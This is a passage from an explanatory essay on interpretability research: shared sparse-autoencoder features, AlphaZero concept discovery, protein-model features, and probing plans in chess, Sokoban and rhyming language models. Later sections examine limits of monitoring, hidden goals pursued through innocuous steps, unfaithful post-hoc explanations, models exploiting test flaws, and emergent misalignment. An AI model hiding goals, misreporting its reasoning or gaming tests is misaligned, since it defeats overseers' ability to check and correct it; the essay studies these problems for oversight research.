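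| Two or three | 1,650 | 0.85 |
| One | 1,144 | 0.84 |
| None | 19,190 | 0.82 |

The correlation falls only slightly for the rarest group, but these figures come from joint selection, which makes the models look more alike. When each model selected entries separately, 925 entries (3.4% of those measured) had a correlation near zero. These were mostly rare, selected a median of 76 times in 300,000 tokens, compared with 1,359 times for entries that correlated above 0.5. Most were active in several models but at different places in the text, so the same entry apparently stood for different things in different models. About 5,300 other entries were active too rarely to measure.

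Even the entries counted as rare here are fairly common. One selected 20 to 99 times in 100,000 tokens is active once every 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, whereas Merullo and colleagues' threshold for a linear relation in OLMo-7B was about once in two billion. The shared dictionary learned from 3.9 million positions, so a concept that occurs once in ten million tokens probably never came up. The published examples of rare shared entries are also very simple. They respond to "free", "i", "bar", "United" (which has two entries) and a punctuation pattern. Four models that read the same word can easily agree that it is there. It would be far more informative if they agreed that a programmer had deliberately weakened an encryption routine.

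The researchers searched for more abstract concepts by testing 13 families of concepts with matched pairs of texts. They kept a candidate entry only if it responded correctly in all four models. Most failed, but one that passed responded to praise in both English and French.

Some of the agreement arises because the training rewards it. In a smaller version of the experiment, Ognev and colleagues removed the requirement that each model's amounts rebuild the others' activations, and the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70. But the encoders are too simple to invent a concept. Each computes weighted sums and sets the negative ones to zero, so an entry can match across models only if all of them hold the relevant information in a form the encoders can extract. The dictionary also worked for models that had no part in creating it. With the entries fixed, the researchers trained a new encoder and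 decoder for Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B, and these rebuilt its activations as accurately as an SAE trained for that model alone.

Two models can hold the same information but use it differently. The researchers strengthened one entry at a time and listed the 30 tokens that each model became most inclined to produce. The lists for two models overlapped by a median of 19%, compared with 0% for mismatched entries. The true agreement is probably higher, because token overlap misses translations. For example, an entry for geology promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. Strengthening entries for broad topics moved the text of several models towards the topic, but strengthening entries that detect a single word never did. Nearly all the rare examples detect a single word, so a supervisor could reuse their labels but shouldn't expect to control a model through them.

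### Finding concepts and acting on them

Weak coverage and unstable features matter more for some uses of SAEs than for others. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones.

A known concept is one the researcher can name at the start, for example to detect it in a text or to make a model's output show more of it. Peng and colleagues cite a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 classification tasks, in which classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the activations. This was true even when labelled examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other, which are the conditions a supervisor faces with a rare concept. This is probably because an SAE discards some of the information in the activations, which also fits the bird results.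 Wu and colleagues found that ordinary prompting steered a model better than its SAE features did. Results like these led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give SAEs a lower priority, although Peng and colleagues note that newer methods do better on known concepts.

In discovery tasks, the researcher is looking for an unknown concept, such as what makes people click on a headline or what distinguishes the responses that human raters prefer. A probe requires the researcher to choose a concept first, but an SAE supplies a long list of candidates, and the researcher can pick those that predict the outcome. One such analysis of data used to train chatbots found that raters often preferred toxic responses. Unreliable features do less harm here because the researcher can label the texts for the suggested concept and check whether the pattern holds without the SAE.

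A supervisor could use an SAE to find concepts to monitor, then collect examples of each and train a probe to detect it. This would work best for concepts that are common in the data but whose importance nobody had noticed. The SAE may have no feature for a rare concept, and even if it does, finding enough examples to check that feature could require searching a very large amount of text.

The check also depends on people recognising the concept once they see it. Peng and colleagues are concerned with concepts that people can recognise in this way. They call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have named it beforehand, even if it is a familiar one, such as surprise.

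## Concepts that go beyond human knowledge

People can't simply recognise a novel concept from examples, because they don't have it yet. Board games provide the best-studied cases, because some programs learned to play without human examples and now play better than any human.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so human data can't explain the concepts it shares with people. For any position, its neural network estimates the likely result and gives each possible move a probability. A search procedure then uses these estimates to explore continuations before choosing a move.

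### Human concepts in a self-taught network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched AlphaZero's network for human chess concepts. They took many of these from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with explicit formulas for concepts such as king safety and threats, and added 116 of their own. For each concept, they trained a separate probe for every layer at many stages of AlphaZero's training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games.

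For many concepts, the probes did badly until about step 32,000 of a million, then improved rapidly. A longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports that after 64,000 steps a probe on the tenth layer explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. From about step 128,000, the piece values that best predicted AlphaZero's evaluations were close to the ones chess beginners learn, in which a queen is worth nine pawns.

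This is good evidence that two learners can learn the same concepts without sharing any data. But it doesn't favour the natural abstraction hypothesis over the convergent one, because people and AlphaZero share the rules of chess and the aim of winning.

The training runs differed on some choices that the rules of chess leave open. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two main replies that many experts consider equally good. Across four training runs, the network gave one of them, the Berlin defence, probabilities of 5.5%, 92.8%, 88.9% and 7.7%. Each run settled on a strong preference, although there is apparently little reason to prefer either reply.

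### What the probes did not explain

Some human concepts hardly showed up. According to the preprint, these mostly concerned pawns, possibly because each probe could use only a few activations and pawns are spread over many squares.

Other concepts became easier and then harder to find in AlphaZero's activations as it grew stronger. For example, the activations matched Stockfish's formula for threats more closely at first, then less closely. This resembles the fall at the end of Olah's curve, for which Hubinger's post gave no observations. But Stockfish's formula is a programmer's approximation of what players mean by a threat, so AlphaZero may have departed from it while still representing threats as players understand them. The later layers may also have stored the information in a form that a linear probe can't read, or discarded it after use.

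McGrath and colleagues also broke the activations down into factors without human labels. Most of the factors in the later layers remained unexplained. They concluded that their concepts mainly described the earlier layers, and that the later ones would require new techniques. Understanding the later layers would be more useful to a supervisor, because they are closer to the choice of move.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in another grandmaster-level chess network. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, compared with 50–65% in deeper layers. Guessing would score 50% if half of the test positions contained each concept. They call this a drift towards "alien representations". The drop is consistent with that, but it shows only that their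 methods became less able to detect the human concepts. It doesn't establish what the deeper layers represent instead.

McGrath and colleagues tested their probes on positions from human games, where human concepts are most likely to apply. A probe for king safety could score very well on those positions and still fail on the strange ones that AlphaZero reaches when it plays itself.

### Searching for concepts that human games lack

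Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess concepts that people don't have and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 Elo points ahead, enough to score about 61% against the weaker one, so any concept that decided these positions was probably one AlphaZero had learned late.

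In each position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and several that it rates as worse. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction $v$ along which the activations are higher at each step of the preferred line ($z_t^+$) than at the same step of a worse line ($z_t^-$):

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t$$

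Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute weights, favours directions that use few activations. In practice the inequality also needs a minimum gap, because setting every weight to zero would otherwise satisfy it. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece. Nobody has to name the concept or label a position, because AlphaZero's search supplies the contrast.

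This procedure yielded many directions, some of which represented known concepts or fit only one position. Two filters then removed most of them.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. Schut and colleagues collected positions that fitted each direction. Their student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that picked the same move as the finished AlphaZero in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on new ones. It improved more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the examples taught something specific.

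The second filter compared each direction with human play. Schut and colleagues ran grandmaster games and AlphaZero's own games through the network, and found the main directions along which the activations varied in each set. Call these $u_i^{H}$ for the human games and $u_i^{A}$ for AlphaZero's. The novelty score measures how much worse the first $k$ human directions are at rebuilding $v$:

$$\min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{H} \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{A} \Big\rVert^2$$

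The researchers kept a concept only if the score was positive for every $k$ they tried. There was some separate reason to expect such concepts, because in layer 19 AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and the human games 7,857, although AlphaZero's positions were no more varied.

A positive score shows that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. People may still have had the idea, since a grandmaster may know of a plan but consider it too risky to play.

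### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never received a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

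| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved. Results rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. The usual formula gives at least 0.32 for these results, which add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles. The gain is probably real, but less certain than the paper suggests.

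The cause of the gain is also unclear. The new puzzles may have been easier by chance, or the grandmasters may have learned to look for odd-looking moves in general, which would help with any AlphaZero puzzle. Schut and colleagues raise this second possibility but reply that players at this level already search for such moves. A second group could have shown the cause by studying random positions from AlphaZero's games, as some of the student networks did, but four world champions are too few to divide into groups.

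The experiment therefore supports a limited claim, that people at the frontier of a field can learn some things from a system that has gone beyond it. It provides much less evidence about how many of the system's concepts such people could learn, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed two filters. The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 or 18 out of every 1,000.

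The share of AlphaZero's concepts that people could learn is unknown. Schut and colleagues' filter rejected 97.6% of candidate concepts, a figure they attribute to their rule for choosing a student, but a rejected concept isn't necessarily unteachable. It may have failed because it was noise or because the earlier versions of AlphaZero had already learned it. The student also had the same design as the teacher, so people might fail to learn a concept that it learns easily, or learn one that it can't.

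*Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero*, a post on LessWrong, connects this work to the problem of the guarded vault. The connection is promising because the method doesn't need human labels, so it can extend to cases that people can't check. But in chess, everybody knows that the contrast between the two lines is that one is better for winning. A supervisor would need a contrast between honest and deceptive reasoning, and would have to know which was which.

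### Unmatched features in protein and genome models

Scientific models offer a second test, since many of them also learn from data that people didn't write. The protein language model ESM-2, for example, learned only from sequences of amino acids, the units that make up a protein, yet its activations contain information about how proteins fold and what they do.

*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared SAE features from two sizes of ESM-2 with 476 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of known proteins. A match required an F1 score above 0.5, and this score is high only if the feature is active on most instances of the concept and on little else. The 3-billion-parameter model had matching features for 233 of the concepts, while the 8-million-parameter model had them for 72 or 95, depending on the type of SAE. The larger model therefore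 represents more of what biologists already know, as people who expect convergence would predict.

The larger model's best dictionary had 20,480 features and produced 2,677 matches between a feature and a concept, so at least 87% of the features matched no concept on the list. Some of these may be noise or may never be active. Others may correspond to known properties that the list leaves out. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) looks for one such property, the local geometry of the folded protein. Any novel concepts would be among the remaining features.

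A different labelling method leaves almost no remainder. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a dictionary of 16,384 features from another protein model, and GPT-5 agents wrote a biological description of each one. Eleven familiar categories, such as binding sites and structural motifs, contain 16,113 of the features, which leaves 271 if each feature belongs to only one category.

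The two studies used different models, but the labelling probably explains most of the contrast. A language model that has to describe a feature will describe it in terms that biologists already use, even when the feature stands for something unknown. This makes such labelling a poor way to discover novel concepts.

Matching features to a database can confirm known categories, but it can't distinguish a discovery from noise. It can also make a feature seem better understood than it is. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that predicts how proteins fold. Most of the model's labelled features detect a family of proteins or a domain (a section that folds as a unit), and are active on only a few amino acids in each member. The label identifies which proteins the feature picks out, but not what the feature responds to at those few positions.

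The review *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025) describes similar work on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Some of Evo 2's features correlate with exons and introns, the parts of a gene that a cell keeps or cuts out before making a protein. Biologists can recognise these features because they already have the concepts. To validate a feature that matches no known concept, they would need an experiment, such as altering the amino acids on which the feature is active and measuring whether the protein still works. If the protein stopped working in a way that the feature predicted and existing theory didn't, they would have good evidence of a new concept, and perhaps enough examples to learn it.

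### Checking a result without sharing its concepts

The protein experiment could also succeed without teaching anyone the concept. Biologists might confirm that the feature predicts which proteins fail but not know why. Chess and Go have the same gap between checking a result and understanding it. In a 2016 game, the Go program AlphaGo surprised Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and the commentators with its 37th move. Anyone could see afterwards that AlphaGo had won, even without understanding the move.

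Mathematics has the strictest checks. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from axioms or earlier results by fixed rules. If an AI system writes a proof in this form, mathematicians can rely on the result without following the argument. They still have to understand the theorem's statement, because the program can't check whether the statement matches what they meant. A checked proof is therefore evidence that people and the system share the concepts in the statement, but not that they share the concepts that led the system to the proof.

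A proof that mathematicians read and find convincing is somewhat better evidence, but they can follow every step and still not see why anyone would have tried it. Using its ideas on a different problem is a more demanding test. The grandmaster study ended with a test of this kind, in which the players had to find moves in positions they hadn't seen. But a player might find the right move by imitating a pattern, without grasping what the examples have in common. Schut and colleagues admit that they can't say exactly what, for AlphaZero, unites the examples of one of their concepts.

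A supervisor would not need to share an AI's concepts if she could reliably check its work. Such checks exist in chess and mathematics because people agreed beforehand on what counts as a win or a valid proof. Nobody has a comparable definition of a harmless plan, and if the supervisor waits to see how a plan turns out, it may be too late to prevent harm.

### New combinations of familiar ideas

If novel concepts are combinations of familiar parts, people should be able to learn them from few examples. The chess results partly support this. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, so a few moves later White could give up the queen for a bishop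 and a knight, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose.

Players have long known about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces, but the grandmaster missed that the two could be combined in this position. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have fixed habits about which ideas apply where, while AlphaZero puts less weight on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

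This evidence warrants some caution. Schut and colleagues point out that describing a new concept in words makes it resemble existing ones, because the words already have meanings. Even a concept with no familiar parts would sound like a combination of familiar ones once someone tried to explain it. If such concepts are harder for a student network to learn, they would also be less likely to reach the grandmasters.

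Formal mathematics shows that people can know all the parts of a concept and still not understand it. In a proof assistant, every new definition must reduce to earlier ones. If each definition uses two from the level below, a definition thirty levels up expands into about a billion basic terms. Mathematicians cope by naming the intermediate levels and learning them one at a time, which can take years. An AI system could build a new hierarchy of definitions much faster than people could learn it.

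Familiar parts also help people follow a combination more than they help them anticipate it. The grandmasters found only a quarter of AlphaZero's plans unaided, though they understood the plans well enough to praise them once they had seen the moves. Even with as much expertise as anyone alive, they still missed 27 of 51 after studying related examples.

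## Whether people can read the plans a model forms

The grandmasters could see AlphaZero's moves and still missed many of the ideas behind them. A supervisor has a harder task, because she needs to know what a system will do before it acts. Ideally she would read its plan from its activations, much as researchers use probes to read concepts. Researchers have done this in a few small cases, for plans in board games, puzzles and lines of verse.

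### What counts as a plan representation

A plan representation is an internal encoding of a future step or state that affects what the system does now. For example, a chess network might encode a rook move it could make next turn, and choose its current move because it makes that rook move possible.

A probe that predicts a model's future step doesn't establish that the model is using a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, but the model doesn't need a plan to print them. The network also may not use the information a probe finds. Researchers therefore have to change the network's encoding of the future step and check whether the model's action changes too.

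Even a successful change to a representation might only force the model to write a particular word, so Hanna and Ameisen require two effects as evidence of planning. In forward planning, the representation causes the model to produce a particular word or idea later. In backward planning, it also causes the model to write text beforehand that prepares for that word or idea. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would have written "is" even without that representation, so it probably didn't plan backward.

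### Future moves in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero. They switched off its search procedure, leaving a network that picks a move from one position in a single pass, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network. The network has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers had a good idea of where to look for it.

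Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

Their main method was activation patching. They made a small change to a position, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran the original position through Leela again, but replaced the activations for one square with those from the changed position. If $p$ is the probability that Leela gives the correct move before the patch and $p'$ the probability afterwards, the effect is the fall in log odds:

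$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would end lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move ends. These effects averaged 0.55, enough to cut 50% to about 37%.

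Information about the third move also has to reach the part of the network that chooses the first. Attention heads move information between positions, which in Leela are squares. In one head in layer 12, the researchers zeroed the single attention weight linking the third move's destination to the first move's. The log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 attention weights together had a much smaller effect. A probe also predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of Leela with random weights.

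These results show that Leela looks ahead in some positions, though Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where look-ahead was especially likely. In 83% of the puzzles, the first two moves end on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The evidence was weaker in the rest. Cruz later found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play, but this behavior varies greatly with the position.

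A network can also look ahead and then act on something else. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors override look-ahead in a chess network. If so, a supervisor could read a plan correctly and still predict the wrong move.

### Routes in a box-pushing game

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, read and changed whole routes planned by an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid with walls. One wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of how it works.

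The researchers began by guessing what the agent's plans would consist of. For each square, they asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and in which direction it would next push a box off it. The answer to each question could be up, down, left, right or never. They labelled every square by watching what the agent went on to do, then trained probes to predict each square's labels from that square's 32 activations alone. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself, so the agent had apparently already worked out the answers.

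The answers for all the squares form a map of arrows, which usually trace a path from each box to a target. The researchers could watch these paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and see the agent replace some routes that turned out to be blocked. When the agent had to wait five turns before moving, its maps became better predictions of what it would do.

To test whether the agent acts on the map, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. They changed a square's activations $g$ by adding the direction $w_k$ that the probe had learned for answer $k$:

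$$g' = g + w_k$$

They added "never" to squares on the short route, and to one square they added the direction that leads into the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route, the rest of which it had to work out itself. The ranges below cover interventions in each of the network's three layers.

| Route the researchers tried to change | Success with the probe's directions | Success with random directions |
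|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's path | 56–81% | 4–32% |

Results varied a lot between sets of random directions, so the baseline is imprecise, but the probe's directions were clearly better. This is close to what a supervisor wants, since she could see the agent's planned route in advance and make the agent choose another.

### Rhymes chosen before the line

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for plans in a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to continue a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, which suggests that the model was considering rhymes before it wrote the second line. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) recount in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*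 that suppressing the "rabbit" features made the line end in "a powerful habit" instead.

The features also affected the words before the rhyme. The "rabbit" feature promoted "like", which sets up the comparison with a starving rabbit, and suppressing the feature changed that part of the line to suit "habit". The intervention worked only at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues then injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of its original line about a peaceful night. These results are good evidence of both forward and backward planning.

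Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may have written the others without planning, or the researchers' tool may have missed the features.

### Whether other language models plan

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, which produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no sign of planning. The features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where cues about sound and compulsion ("had to") combined to select it.

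The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs of values by the second value. The programming language counts from 0, so the model needed to write the number 1 late in the line of code. A feature for "1" was active several words before that point. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket too soon and the program failed its test. The model switched between planning and improvising across similar tasks, and even from one word to the next.

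*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested rhymes in three families of open models, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme much better from the line break than from the first word of the new line. The study then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, with a wide margin of error (48–78%) because the main tests used only five pairs of poems. In every other model, the replacement had almost no effect, and the model kept attending to the last word of the first line. A probe at the line break would therefore have found what looked like a plan in the largest Qwen and Llama models, although neither used it.

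Ma and Rui got the same result by steering, a method that needs more data. In the version that *What's the plan?* (2026) describes, a researcher subtracts the average activations for lines that rhyme with "sick" from those for lines that rhyme with "pain", adds the difference at an early position, and checks whether the rhyme changes several words later.

Hanna and Ameisen used simpler tasks to see how planning develops as models grow. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Of five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, usually chose "an" when it was correct. Suppressing the features for the planned word made the correct choice less likely, and strengthening them helped even models that usually failed. In couplets, though, the models seldom planned much. Steering the larger models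 towards a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time, but the words they wrote before it didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach.

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models learn to plan one task at a time and have no single mechanism for planning. If so, a supervisor is unlikely to find one part of the network where all plans are stored. Their results may understate planning in current systems. In ordinary training on text, a model that fails to prepare for a word is still shown the correct one, so poor planning does little harm to its performance. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs encourages planning more, because the model must continue from what it has already written.

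### Plans in unknown units

In all three successful experiments, the researchers knew the units of the plan before they looked for it. A chess move goes from one square to another, and Leela has separate activations for each square. Bush and colleagues chose their arrows in advance. A rhyme is a word in the model's vocabulary, so researchers can recognise a feature for it by the words that the feature makes more likely.

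Nainani and colleagues count a feature as part of a plan only if it strongly promotes a specific word that the model later writes. A plan to gain a user's trust before asking for a password may have no such word, in which case their test would miss it. Hanna and Ameisen recognise this problem and suggest a way to trace hidden goals that never produce a telltale word. Researchers would start from a direction in the model's activations that represents a general action, such as making a particular suggestion, and work back to its causes. Hanna and Ameisen note that little research has tried this.

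Knowing only some of the units could be misleading. If Bush and colleagues had thought to probe for the agent's steps but not for the boxes, their probes would have shown an accurate path around the grid without revealing that its purpose was to move boxes. A supervisor might likewise see every file an agent intends to open but miss why it intends to open them.

The Sokoban study also suggests how a supervisor might get warnings without knowing what units an agent plans in. The researchers took their labels from the agent's later behaviour, so in principle a probe could learn to predict any event that someone can record, such as whether an agent will delete a log file within the next hour. But the probe would need many recorded examples, and deliberate sabotage should provide very few. Activation patching also needs past examples. Researchers can copy activations from a run in which an agent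 did something harmful into a run in which it didn't, and see whether the harm follows. This could show where the plan is stored even if nobody can name its parts, but only after the agent has done the harmful thing at least once.

An exhaustive search isn't practical either. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, each with about 16,000 features in the dictionary that Nainani and colleagues used, so a text of 100 tokens has about 42 million combinations of layer, feature and position to test. Their shortcuts reduce this number by a factor of roughly 10,000, partly by discarding features that don't promote a word the model later writes, which can't be done without known units.

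Even when people can read every step of a plan, they may not understand the reason for each one. A supervisor would then depend on the system to explain its reasons, which it may not be able to put into words.

### From a line of verse to a day's work

The plans in these experiments are very short compared with the tasks AI agents now carry out. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came on average eight tokens after the line break. METR, an organisation that evaluates risks from AI, measures agents by their time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an agent is predicted to complete half the time. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated in May 2026 that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55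 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning and computer security.

An agent doesn't need to plan a whole task in advance, even one that takes a person 16 hours. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems. An agent can plan one repair, look at the result and plan again, so its activations at any one moment might hold only the next few steps. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) supports this for models that reason in writing. It finds a "myopic planning horizon", in which activations mainly support the next step of the reasoning and seldom encode the full sequence of steps. In simple tasks, however, the early activations may contain a rough idea of the answer.

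Short plans would be easier to read, but a supervisor also wants to know which goals persist from one plan to the next. An agent with the goal of keeping its access to a server could pursue it through hundreds of short plans that each look like an ordinary repair. None of the experiments on chess, Sokoban or rhyme tested for a goal that lasts through many rounds of planning. The agents in them had one fixed, known task.

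### Plans that are written down

Models write down parts of their long plans in reasoning text, in notes to themselves and in messages to other agents. One reason is that each layer of a language model can use only what the layers below it have computed, so the number of layers limits how many sequential reasoning steps the model can take before it writes a token. That token then goes back in at the first layer, and the model can build on it. Another reason is that an agent that restarts with an empty context loses its earlier activations and keeps only its notes.

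In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many steps models can plan without writing anything down. Their puzzle is a map with several branches of equal length leading out from a centre. The model sees a list of the links and the end point of one branch, and has to name the first stop on the way there from the centre. The branches look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the whole branch.

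| Model and method | Longest branch on which it beat guessing |
|---|---|
| Small network trained only on this puzzle | 3 steps |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, with further training on the puzzle | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, shown a few examples, with its written reasoning switched off | 7 steps |
| Models trained to write out their reasoning | 20 steps, the longest tested |

Models trained on five-step puzzles could sometimes solve puzzles of up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding the method when training rewards only the final answer. They also cite earlier work in which small networks learned to plan at least 15 steps without writing them out, because their training included both easy and hard puzzles. The limit therefore depends partly on training, and a developer could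 raise it without intending to. Seven steps may also be enough for some harmful decisions, such as not reporting a mistake.

A supervisor can learn a model's plan from what it writes only if the text is legible, meaning that she can understand it, and faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually determines the model's behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues found a simple failure of faithfulness when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Inside the model, one set of features estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, Claude gave a legible explanation of a calculation it had not done, the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

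Claude gave that explanation after it had already answered, so the answer didn't depend on the text. In the 20-step puzzles, models probably rely heavily on the written steps, because they couldn't solve such long puzzles without them. A supervisor therefore has more reason to trust reasoning that the model needs in order to succeed. This fits the finding that models which exploit flaws in their tests often write about it in their reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen also cite work in which researchers induced models to pursue a secret goal and caught them by reading what they wrote.

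This may not last, because larger models may be able to plan more steps without writing them down. A model may also need to write down how it will do something but not why. For example, an agent's notes could list every file to change in the right order but omit the reason for choosing those files, if that reason takes only a few steps to work out.

Researchers can test a written plan the same way they test an internal one, by changing it. If an agent writes in its notes that it will repair the login page next, they can change the note to name a different page and see which one the agent repairs. If it still repairs the login page, the note was not guiding it. If it follows the changed note, the note affects its actions, although the agent may still have a purpose that it never wrote down.

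## Whether dangerous intent must use concepts people share

Even if a supervisor can't follow an agent's plan, she may be able to tell that the agent intends to deceive her. The plan might depend on chemistry she has never studied, but to mislead her the agent also has to work out what she will believe. This suggests an argument with two premises:

1. To deceive a person deliberately, a system has to model what that person believes.
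2. A system that models people well does so with concepts close to theirs.

If both hold, concepts such as belief, secrecy and suspicion should be active in any system that is deliberately deceiving people, however strange the technical side of its plan. A supervisor could then look for those concepts and ignore the technical details.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, but it covers only deception that a system works out for itself. A stick insect fools birds without modelling what they believe, because birds have eaten the insects that looked less like twigs. Training could similarly select for misleading behaviour in a system that has no model of the people it misleads.

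The second premise seems more likely to hold for deception than for most tasks, because human concepts are part of what a deceptive system has to predict. In the example of the guarded vault, the system might track the diamond as a pattern of particles, but to predict that the guard will be satisfied, it still has to represent what the guard means by "the diamond is safe". Christiano and colleagues imagined a system that predicts society without representing anyone's beliefs. Such a system might foresee which rumour would calm a city, but it would be poorly equipped to mislead a particular supervisor about the contents of a file.

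Even if both premises are true, they show only that the concepts are active. The supervisor's tools may miss the concepts, and finding them doesn't prove that the system is doing anything wrong.

### Villains from human stories

Training a language model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it behave harmfully in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, traced this effect to internal features for badly behaved characters. Strengthening one of these, which they call a "toxic persona" feature, made models more misaligned, and weakening it made them less so. The feature also distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before tests of the models' answers revealed a problem.

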